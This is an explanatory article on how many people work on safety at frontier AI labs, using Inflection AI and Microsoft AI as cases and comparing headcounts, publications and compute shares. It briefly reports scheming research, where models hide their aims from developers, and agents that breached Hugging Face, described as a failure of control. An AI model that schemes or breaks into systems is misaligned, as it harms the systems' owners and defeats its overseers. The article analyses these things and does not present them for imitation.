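# Small safety teams at fast-growing AI labs: whether they pose a risk, and how to judge a lab's safety commitments

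## What does a safety team do, and why did Inflection AI's small one cause concern?

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the largest scale of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its safety team is the group of people whose main job is to find, prevent or respond to harm from its models, whatever the company calls them. Some companies have added computing power very fast while hiring few people for this work, and the leaders of some of these companies have written and spoken at length about how dangerous AI could become.

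In 2023, Inflection AI, a start-up of about 40 people, was assembling one of the largest computing clusters in the world while its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, was publishing a book on how to contain AI. The case raised the questions of whether a small safety team is a danger in itself or only a sign of one, and how outsiders can tell a working team from a stated intention. Judging the case requires some understanding of what safety staff at a lab do.

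### From training to release

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from the division of Microsoft that Suleyman now runs, describes the usual training sequence, which starts with pre-training. The model learned to predict text by training on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, books and academic papers, using roughly 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. A shorter stage of 3.55 trillion tokens then put more weight on science, mathematics and programming. These stages give a model broad knowledge but don't determine how it should behave.

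Reinforcement learning determines much of that. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Microsoft produced three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for writing software and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model. The report calls balancing helpfulness and safety a key technical difficulty, because training for safety teaches the model to refuse some requests while training for helpfulness teaches it to comply, so improving one carelessly makes the other worse.

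Testing runs alongside this work. Staff measured the model against public benchmarks and their own safety tests. Red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find where it fails, worked throughout development, and an independent round of red-teaming supplemented the internal one. Customers got access only after this testing, at first through a private preview. After release, a lab still has to monitor how people use the model indefinitely.

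### The jobs inside a safety team

Alignment research is the attempt to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Part of it is routine, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training moves the model towards the answers they preferred. The harder part is finding out whether such methods will still work on future models that are more capable than the people who check them.

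Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some measure ordinary misbehaviour. In its safety documentation for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a 2026 model, OpenAI estimated from real conversations with an earlier model that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other protection applied, leaving about 466 violations per million outputs. Other tests cover much rarer and worse dangers. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from Elon Musk's company xAI, sorts the behaviours it tests into malicious use and loss of control. It separately assesses what the model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

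Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitoring, and account enforcement that a lab uses to prevent harmful use of its model. Abuse response is the part of this work done by people, who read the alerts, decide whether a pattern is an attack or a misunderstanding, and suspend the account or leave it alone. They also hear complaints when a decision was wrong. Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* gave its support team the power to suspend accounts or restrict content, and let users appeal to that same team.

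Security staff protect the lab's systems, especially the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Internal governance covers who may approve a release and on what evidence. Most large labs now publish part of this in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the non-profit evaluator that introduced the idea in 2023, describes these policies as protocols for keeping risk at an acceptable level, with evaluations typically run during training and before and after deployment.

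These jobs guard against different kinds of harm. Everyday harms, such as fraud, sexual image abuse and bad advice to someone in a crisis, come from ordinary use or misuse of present systems. Catastrophic harms are mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Abuse response deals mostly with everyday harms. Security deals more with catastrophic ones, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's monitoring or account bans. Evaluations and safeguards address both kinds, though rarely with the same people, since few are experts in both suicide prevention and virology. Alignment research also addresses both, as it includes the tuning that keeps today's chatbots civil and the unsolved problem of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. A lab can therefore be decently staffed for one kind of harm and have nobody working on the other, which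 a single headcount does not show.

### Inflection AI in 2023

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later took a policy role at Google. In 2022 he started Inflection with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Investors put more than a billion dollars into the company. Its product was Pi, a chatbot meant to be part supportive friend, part therapist and part assistant.

In *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nikola Jurkovic (2023) argued that Inflection AI should be counted among the frontier labs, alongside OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work.) He pointed to its funding, its current models, its plans for bigger ones and above all its computing power. Inflection intended to build a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, though Jurkovic's estimates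 of the computing power it was already using spanned a factor of about 100. He found about 40 employees on LinkedIn, none of whom visibly worked on safety at the company, and 19 open positions, 2 of which were in safety. He guessed that fewer than five people there worked on safety.

The total headcount is reliable, since Suleyman himself told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, that "we're only 40 people at the moment". The figure for safety staff is much less reliable, as Jurkovic partly conceded.

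A count of safety staff based on LinkedIn can miss people, because users write their own profiles and lab job titles are vague, on purpose or by habit. Inflection advertised one of its safety posts as *Member of Technical Staff, Safety*, and anyone who took that job but left "Safety" off their profile would not have been counted. The count would also miss outside specialists hired for red-teaming, and an engineer who spent half the week tuning Pi's refusals under some other title. But the count can also overstate a lab's safety work, since a person with "safety" in their title may have little time, little computing power and no say over a launch.

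Job listings are even weaker evidence. They show which roles a company hoped to fill on one day, and a lab with no safety staff could post the same two openings as a lab with a complete team. Two of 19 openings is a little over a tenth, and a tenth of 40 staff is four people, which fits the guess, but companies don't necessarily hire in proportion to their existing staff. "Fewer than five" is a reasonable estimate from such material, though seven or eight would not be shocking.

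The advertisement gives more detail about the work than about staff numbers. The person in that one post might build evaluations, write tools for monitoring and reporting unsafe user behaviour, curate data, and train models to follow the company's safety policies, which together cover three or four of the jobs described above. In a company of 40, some of this doubling up is unavoidable, and it may even help, because the person who finds a fault can also fix it. But investigating suspicious accounts leaves that person less time to design tests for biological weapons knowledge.

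### What Suleyman and his company promised

Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, warns that AI could end in disaster in several ways and sets out a ten-part agenda for containing it. The proposals include an "Apollo programme" for technical safety research, audits of AI companies, and the use of choke points to slow development and buy time.

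In July 2023 Inflection AI and six larger firms made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. In a statement marking the occasion, *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection said that safety was "at the heart of our mission" and the reason it was founded. It complained that the field had been stuck in meetings, journals and Twitter threads. It promised that an internal safety team would continuously test its models for risks and that it would keep a public list of Pi's known limitations, and said that a paper on the safety of its systems was on the way.

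Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) followed at the end of October and was much more detailed. It describes a "dedicated in-house safety team" that reviews every model before launch, does not answer to any product or technical team, and can force the company to delay a launch or scrap a feature. Under the policy, a model that fails the internal tests is not released. Mental health professionals had helped test how Pi handled difficult conversations, and a separate effort had looked at biosecurity. After launch, according to the policy, the safety team monitored the platform around the clock, and automatic systems alerted on-call experts to unusual behaviour.

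On paper this is a serious design. Independence and the power to stop a launch matter more than several extra staff. But the policy omits the size of the team. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and holidays. If Jurkovic's guess was right and still held in October, continuous human monitoring would have taken up the whole team, leaving no one for pre-launch reviews, research or red-teaming. More likely, software does the monitoring and alerts someone on call. That is a legitimate way to run a small service, but it is much less than the policy's wording suggests.

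The policy's section on research into AI risks also leaves out loss of control. It covers psychology, sociology, companionship and a proposed international panel on AI safety. Yet the July statement said AI might surpass people at every mental task within about a decade, and called containing such systems "the great challenge before us".

### His reasons

The omission was deliberate, judging by Suleyman's interview with 80,000 Hours. Rob Wiblin pressed him on how he could be so worried about AI and still be building one of the world's largest supercomputers for it.

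Suleyman responded by distinguishing misuse from autonomy. He thought people with bad intentions could soon do serious damage with AI's help, while a model slipping out of human control was a problem for roughly ten years later. He saw no evidence yet of a path to runaway self-improvement. He still gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the decade, and named two abilities that should give developers pause: setting goals and acting on them without human oversight, and rewriting or retraining oneself. Inflection was working on neither. By this reasoning, a very large training run that produced only a better chatbot was not dangerous.

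He also argued that governments and rivals wanted these models so badly that Inflection's absence would change nothing, and that a company building frontier models gets a seat at the White House and a chance to test its safety ideas in practice. He said larger models had so far proved easier to align than small ones. Pi could not write code, other developers could not build on it, and he said none of the known tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules worked on it. He considered most of the wider threats in his book "things that the nation-state has to address", and thought a company's part was to argue for regulation. He admired content moderation tools like those OpenAI had released, and said Inflection would put more people on such work once it was "a little bit bigger and a bit more stable".

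Some of this reasoning is sound. A chatbot that can't write code and that outside developers can't build on is less useful to a fraudster than a general-purpose model, so it needs fewer people to monitor it for misuse. And if loss of control was ten years away, a company of 40 could reasonably leave that research to others for a while.

But the same argument makes the near-term work more important. Anyone who believes that misuse and everyday harm are the pressing problems should want staff working on them, especially since Inflection invited lonely and distressed people to confide in Pi. The point about rivals bears on whether Inflection should have existed, not on how many safety staff it should have had. He invited people to send him counterexamples on Twitter to his claim that Pi resisted manipulation, but he acknowledged that Inflection had published nothing on its alignment work that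 an outsider could check. He could also promise to hire later without giving anything up, which matters a great deal in judging any lab's commitments.

In the last minutes, Wiblin observed that ten years is not long for a problem this hard. Suleyman agreed and said, "We need 10x more people focused on misalignment," although outsiders could not see anyone at his own company who was focused on it.

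Suleyman's ten-year estimate now looks too optimistic in one respect. By September 2026 he was describing models that could breach computer systems. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, an interview for *Fortune*, gave the example of a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent that breaks into a website is far from the existential threat he had placed a decade away, but the attack was a failure of control as well as a misuse problem, and it came three years after his estimate.

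### After the move to Microsoft

It is unknown whether Inflection would have hired more safety staff as it grew, because most of its employees left for Microsoft in March 2024, about half a year after the interview. Suleyman became head of a new consumer AI division there. The following month, Jurkovic added a note to his post saying that after the break-up he no longer thought Inflection was on track to be a major lab. His complaint had been about the gap between what the company said about safety and the safety staff anyone could see, not about any injury Pi had caused. The episode is not evidence that small safety teams lead to harm.

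At first, Suleyman's work at Microsoft was limited by the company's agreement with OpenAI, which barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) it could use to train a model. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that those limits no longer applied and that he was setting up a "MAI Superintelligence Team" (MAI is short for Microsoft AI). Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* reported that Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, would join it. Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that frontier models were still "a good year or two" away.

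In 2023 he had said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. Now he was trying to build one, which he called "humanist superintelligence", and his language about control had grown stronger. His founding essay for Microsoft AI argued that people would have to contain and align such a system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He had also relaxed his restraint about autonomy. One of the three specialist models behind MAI-Thinking-1 was built for agentic coding and tool use, which means it carries out a chain of steps by itself. That falls well short of the system he had warned about, one that invents its own goals. But it is clearly more autonomous than Pi, which shows that a limit is a weak safeguard when it depends on one company's choice of product.

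More commitments followed in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct meant to guide its models' development from 2027. The code, which is 37 pages long according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), sets out a chain of command and a list of constraints on the models. On the same day Suleyman told Herrera that labs should disclose how capable their models are to responsible third parties. He also dismissed an estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame". At the end of November he said more bluntly that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

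It is harder to establish how many people work on safety. Suleyman calls the whole group a "small but exceptional team", a description that doesn't show how its work is divided. The company's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety testing, names no safety staff, and under "acceptable use policy" states only that the provider has not supplied the information. The technical report is better evidence that people work on safety, since it documents safety training, internal safety tests and two kinds of red-teaming.

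The most direct evidence of dedicated safety staff is an undated Microsoft AI job advertisement, *Member of Futures Team (Frontier Risk & Alignment)*, which describes a sub-team for frontier risk and alignment within a larger "Futures" group. The person hired will lead research on topics such as preparing for superintelligence and the safety of many agents acting together, write papers and briefings, and help define how the company's models should behave. They will also "inform" testing, mitigation and decisions about whether a model is ready for release, working with colleagues in red-teaming, security, public policy and Microsoft's Responsible AI group. Work that one person might have done at Inflection is therefore spread across several departments at Microsoft, so counting only the sub-team would underestimate how many people work on safety.

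The advertisement gives no headcount, and it is the same sort of evidence that Jurkovic had to work with in 2023. It also has the same problem with titles, because the pay section classes this alignment research post as "Technical Program Management".

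## How many people work on safety at the frontier labs?

The best-known public figure is about 373 people, or 3.4% of the combined staff of four frontier labs. It comes from an opinion column, not the labs. Other counts give very different results, mostly because they include different people.

### Counts from outside

About 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg. In the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She thought investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems.

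Olson called this a rough estimate, and according to Mentat she did not say how she counted or which jobs qualified. The omission is serious because alignment research, red-teaming, abuse response and policy are separate jobs, and a count of people in all four could easily be several times a count of alignment researchers alone.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the labs are. Mentat reports roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Olson's earlier column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,000. If all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would make up 8.5% of its workforce. The share implied by these figures must be lower, because some of the 170 work at DeepMind.

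Six months before Olson, Stephen McAleese used a different method in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed about 70 organisations that do technical safety research and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. (One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the equivalent shared among several people.) His total was about 600 FTEs for the whole field, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's new superintelligence safety group. By these estimates, the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, had more technical safety staff than any lab.

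McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". At the labs, he tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (research into how models work internally). He acknowledged that this leaves out staff who work on safety some of the time, and that there could be many of them.

The two counts differ most for OpenAI, at 15 people in September 2025 and about 200 in March 2026. Hiring can't explain much of the difference. In McAleese's own model, the field grows by 21% a year, and at that rate OpenAI would have added one or two people in six months.

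An undercount explains some of the difference. One commenter on McAleese's post put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. A third noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he estimated that there had been under 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was over 100. This commenter argued that if each update found people who had already been in the field for years, the 2025 total was probably also 50–100% too low.

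McAleese replied that part of the rise came from adding organisations and part from a change in his model. The old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new one used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than they appear, though McAleese accepted that his figures for the labs could be too low.

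Even if the reader was right and all of McAleese's figures should be doubled, the figure for DeepMind and Anthropic would rise from 70 to 140, fairly close to the 170 left over in Olson's count, but the figure for OpenAI would rise from 15 to 30, far below 200. The most likely explanation is that the 200 includes kinds of work that McAleese left out, such as building safeguards for products, although he may also have missed many researchers there. For technical safety research alone, 100 to 400 people across the four labs in early 2026 seems a reasonable range. The number doing safety work of any kind could be much larger, but neither count establishes that number.

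### What the labs answered when asked

The simplest way to improve on these guesses is to ask the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, did so in the company survey for its safety ratings. The results are in an appendix to its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

The question was well designed. It covered teams working mainly on technical safety research, such as interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Companies were to give each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. They were to count each person once, under that person's main team, and to separate immediate product safety (filters, or defences against users who try to talk a model out of its rules) from longer-term research.

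Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to give a number, reporting "10+" technical staff in what it calls its Safety Center. But it described the team's mission as immediate product safety, which the survey was meant to keep separate from research, so the figure isn't comparable with McAleese's 40 for Anthropic.

OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, and listed eight "subteams and projects". These include interpretability, alignment evaluations, dangerous capability evaluations and work against scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. McAleese's figure of 15 would mean about two people for each, which is another reason to think it was too low. But the list doesn't confirm the figure of 200, since one person could work on several projects.

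Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team and safeguards groups, and said it had others. Meta named a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Google DeepMind answered other parts of the survey, but its entry for this question appears to be blank. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba Cloud, the other four companies that the Future of Life Institute rated, did not return the survey.

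A missing number in these answers isn't good evidence of a small safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the largest safety staffs of the nine and gave no figure, while a company with a little over ten people did. Labs may want to keep staffing numbers from competitors and recruiters, or may dislike how the figure looks beside their total headcount. They may also find it hard to decide who counts as safety staff.

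### Work that crosses team boundaries

Google DeepMind illustrates that last difficulty. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, DeepMind's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Two years earlier, this team did much of the work on DeepMind's safety framework. That work has since expanded to "a huge number of teams across Google". The safety team also works with Google's security staff on monitoring the AI agents the company uses internally, and with the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, on its behavior.

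Shah and Farquhar give no headcount, and a count of their team would be less informative now than in 2024 because it would leave out the colleagues elsewhere in Google who took on part of the team's work. Counting those colleagues would require estimating how much of each person's time goes to safety. Many of them also aren't on DeepMind's payroll, so DeepMind's total staff count would leave them out too.

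The change doesn't mean the core team has enough people. In a recruitment post, the same team at Google DeepMind said its biggest resource bottleneck by far was people. Recruiters have an obvious reason to write that, but the post also mentions access to substantial computing power, so the complaint is at least specific to staffing.

The people working on safety at Anthropic are also hard to count. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's preparations into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and the company expects many of the goals to need people from many departments. An exact count is available for one small part of this work, the Safeguards Research Team. When Anthropic introduced the team in 2025, it named all ten members, including the leader, Mrinank Sharma.

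Even those ten are hard to classify. They study how to stop users getting round a model's rules, how to automate red-teaming, and how to monitor models for misuse and misalignment. Part of their research is therefore on misalignment, but someone counting alignment researchers by team name would leave them out. A count of safeguards staff might also stop at these ten and miss the larger Safeguards organisation, which builds the systems that protect the released product and maintains the rules for users.

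### Publications and job advertisements

Some observers measure what the labs publish instead of counting staff. They sort a lab's papers and blog posts by topic and work out what share is about safety. This requires only public material, but as with headcounts, the result depends on what counts as safety work.

In May 2026, Anthropic's website listed 221 posts under seven research teams. Safety's share of these posts ranges from 23% to 67%, depending on which teams count as safety teams. The alignment team had 51 posts, or 23%. Adding the 35 posts on interpretability, which Anthropic describes as a foundation for AI safety, raises the share to 39%. The frontier red team's 38 posts bring it to 56%, and the 25 posts on societal impacts bring it to 67%. The remaining posts came from the economics, engineering and science teams.

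None of these percentages is a good guide to staffing. Labs publish safety research freely but keep secret most of the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would copy it. Safety therefore makes up a larger share of their publications than of their staff. But Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to Gemini, which lowers safety's share of its publications even if the size of its safety team doesn't change.

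Publication counts also miss a lot of safety work. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's work on mitigations is unpublished, as are its recent experiments on having AI systems debate each other. But the team also advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, and someone counting carelessly could credit those to DeepMind's own staff. A short blog post also counts the same as a paper that took ten people a year.

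Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the labs' open positions in early March 2026, the same month as Olson's column. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share of open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

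They also report that OpenAI had 21 openings for its chip project, about 3% of its total, which implies around 700 openings. About 50 of those would be in research and nearly 200 in sales and related roles, which is close to Mentat's figure for OpenAI's entire safety staff.

The comparison gives some idea of OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show how many people work on safety, because Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety as a separate category. Their research figure presumably combines safety researchers with people who make models more capable, while abuse response and security jobs would mostly fall under other headings. They also warn that one job advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

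### One lab, several percentages

This table uses made-up numbers for an imaginary lab with 2,000 employees to show how much the count of safety staff depends on who is included. Each row adds one group to the groups above it.

| Who counts as safety staff | People added | Running total | Share of 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 40 | 40 | 2% |
| Evaluators and red-teamers | 30 | 70 | 3.5% |
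| Safeguards engineers | 60 | 130 | 6.5% |
| Abuse response staff | 70 | 200 | 10% |
| Security staff | 100 | 300 | 15% |

A critic could report that 2% of this lab's staff work on safety, the lab could say 15%, and both would be correct under different definitions of safety work. The narrower definition, which gives 2%, suits someone worried about loss of control over future models, but it leaves out nearly everyone who deals with everyday harms.

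The last row is the most debatable because some of the 100 security staff would protect laptops and payroll, as at any software company. If only 40 of them protect the model's weights and the systems around them, the total drops to 240 people, or 12%.

The official share also leaves out contractors. If the imaginary lab replaced its 70 abuse response employees with 200 contractors, its share would fall from 15% to about 12% (230 of the remaining 1,930 employees), even though more people would be doing the work. Part-time work is left out too. If 100 engineers each spend a fifth of their time on refusals, the official share omits the equivalent of 20 full-time employees.

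The safety share depends as much on the total number of employees as on the number of safety staff. If the lab hires 1,000 salespeople and keeps its existing staff, the share falls from 15% to 10% under the widest definition of safety staff and from 2% to 1.3% under the narrowest. The job advertisements suggest that something close to this is happening. Mentat notes that three days after Olson's column, reports appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount within the year. If it did so without adding safety staff, its safety share would roughly halve. The same people would be doing the same work, although they might have many more products and customers to cover.

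Differences between companies also distort the totals. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own, and its safety share looks higher than it would at a stand-alone company. xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, such as labelling examples for training, work that the other labs tend to outsource. Filling those jobs with employees would lower xAI's safety share, but with only two or three safety staff, that share is already so small that the change would be negligible. Dividing safety researchers by all researchers would be a fairer comparison, but the labs would have to publish both numbers.

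Olson's 3.4% could therefore describe labs with respectable safety research teams if she left out abuse response and security, or very small ones if she included them. The figure is good evidence that full-time safety specialists are a small minority at these companies, but much weaker evidence about whether there are too few of them. A percentage may also be the wrong way to judge that. If Inflection AI had four safety staff in 2023, their share of its workforce was about three times the average Olson found at the far larger labs, yet four people were too few for continuous human monitoring.

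## Should safety staff grow with the scale of training?

One could compare a lab's safety staff with its training compute rather than with its total workforce. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, whereas the number of salespeople at a lab has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Jurkovic made this kind of comparison when he raised his concern about Inflection AI, contrasting the size of its planned cluster with the handful of people who might be working on safety.

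### The ratio at Inflection AI

Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a realistic assumption is that they do 40% of what they could. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives the training compute:

22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

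That is about three times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If four people at Inflection worked on safety, the company had about 0.6 safety staff per 10²⁵ FLOP. With five, it would still have had fewer than one.

Commenters on Jurkovic's post corrected errors in his units. It is easy to confuse FLOP, a total number of operations, with FLOP/s, a speed, and doing so over a 90-day run changes the answer by a factor of nearly eight million. Even with the right units, the result is rough, because it describes what the planned cluster could do in three months rather than any particular model. A 180-day run would halve the ratio even if the safety team stayed the same.

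The ratio also falls quickly over time. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six times), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table below starts from Inflection's numbers and assumes that each year compute grows fivefold and the safety team doubles.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Safety staff | Staff per 10²⁵ FLOP | Staff needed to keep the first ratio |
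|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 0.23 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 16 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 3 | 8.8 × 10²⁷ | 32 | 0.04 | 500 |

After two more years, the last column would reach 12,500 people, roughly the entire workforce of the four labs Olson wrote about. No lab could hire safety staff at that rate for long. Even doubling every year is fast, since the whole field of technical AI safety grows by 21% a year in McAleese's model.

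The ratio also falls much more slowly if scale is measured by the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI estimates grows 2.5-fold a year. For a team that doubles every year, the ratio of staff to that computing power falls by a fifth annually, instead of three fifths.

The ratio of safety staff to training compute adds little to a plain headcount when comparing frontier labs, because they train at broadly similar scales by definition. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With two or three safety staff, xAI would have about 0.05 per 10²⁵ FLOP. If OpenAI trained a model of the same size with a safety staff of 200, it would have 4. That difference comes entirely from the headcounts, because the compute is the same. Exact compute figures are also hard to get, and labs don't seem to disclose their biggest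 runs, since a model from 2025 still held the record.

### What creates the work

The case for any ratio of safety staff to training compute depends on whether the safety workload grows with compute. Some of it does, but much of it depends on other factors.

The evaluation workload is roughly the number of models multiplied by the number of dangerous abilities that staff test for. A lab that releases two models a year and tests each for four abilities must do eight assessments. If it releases six models and tests each for six abilities, it must do 36, even if none of the new models took more compute to train.

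Compute does affect what those assessments have to cover. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) points out that unforeseen abilities appear as developers scale up their systems, and that people often discover them only after release. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. A lab that trains a much larger model than its previous ones therefore has good reason to test it longer and more widely.

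It's unclear how much longer safety work takes as training scales up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, while compute has multiplied, so the work could be growing much more slowly than compute. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in danger. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) assumed that every 5 points doubles the danger, while admitting that this was heavily simplified. On that assumption, danger would increase sevenfold each year, faster than compute.

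The work of responding to abuse grows with the number of users and what the product lets them do. If two models are trained with the same compute, but one has ten thousand users and the other has a hundred million, a lab needs far more people to handle fraud reports and suspended accounts for the second.

Internal monitoring grows with the number of AI agents working inside the lab. These agents write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to sensitive systems, so someone or something has to check what they do. The compute that agents use in their work, rather than the compute used to train them, is a fairly good guide to how much monitoring is needed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measuring the oversight of agents, the share of research that AI performs, and the allocation of compute. EconoTimes'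 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute went to AI-driven work in one week of July. If that share stays the same while the total quadruples, the agents do four times as much work that needs checking.

By contrast, some research, such as working out how to detect deception in a model's internal activity, takes about as many people whether the lab then applies the method to one model or ten. Training bigger models doesn't remove the need for this research. Bengio and colleagues noted that some aspects of robustness (behaving reliably in new situations) improve with scale, while others stay the same or get worse.

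Training compute therefore predicts reasonably well when a lab needs new tests and tighter security, and total compute predicts reasonably well how much agent activity it has to monitor. Neither predicts the need for abuse response or basic safety research. A lab also needs some safety staff whatever its size, so a small lab needs more of them relative to its compute than a large one, and even a well-run lab's ratio is likely to fall somewhat as it grows. Inflection's 0.6 is worrying mainly because four people are too few to cover the separate jobs, and they would still be too few if the cluster were half the size.

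### A fixed share of resources

A lab that can't multiply its safety staff by five every year could instead reserve a constant share of its resources for safety, so that safety resources grow with the lab. In the best-known proposal of this kind, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to the funding for capabilities. At the time, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that safety problems needed dedicated work and might not be solved in time even with it.

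The paper doesn't derive the figure of one-third. That share also includes a wide range of work, from interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities to reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A lab that adopted the figure could count much of what its evaluation and safeguards staff already do toward it.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, so it would have to multiply that share by more than five to reach a third. But budgets also include salaries, and safety's share of those could be higher or lower. Gan (2026) pointed out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

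The share of compute that goes to safety is in some ways more informative than the share of staff, because even a large team can't run large experiments without chips. If the share stays constant, safety compute also grows with the lab's total, without any hiring. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.39 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so a constant share for safety would have meant four times as much spending. But people still have to design the experiments, and some valuable safety work, such as interviewing virologists about what a test should contain, uses almost no compute. The 6% is also a share of research at one lab, so it isn't directly comparable to the 3.4% in Olson's column, which is a share of all employees at four labs.

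Later proposals mostly concern compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for US regulation, suggests legally requiring labs to use at least about 25% of their compute for safety research. The minimum would start near 5%, low enough to do little harm if a lab secretly used all of it to make its models more capable, and rise once the rules were working. The 25% minimum is stricter than it looks next to Bengio's one-third, because it applies to all of a lab's compute, including the compute used to serve customers.

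Gan's economic model shows the difference. At full speed, his imaginary lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Giving safety a third of the 55% used for research and development would take about 18% of all compute. If the extra safety compute came out of capability research, that share would fall from 50% to about 37%. Gan assumes that the pace of progress varies with the square root of the compute behind it, and the square root of 37/50 is about 0.86, so progress would slow by about 14%. The AI Futures Project would also reserve 70% for outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research. By the same formula, progress would drop to about a third of its full speed, not counting any safety work that also makes models more capable.

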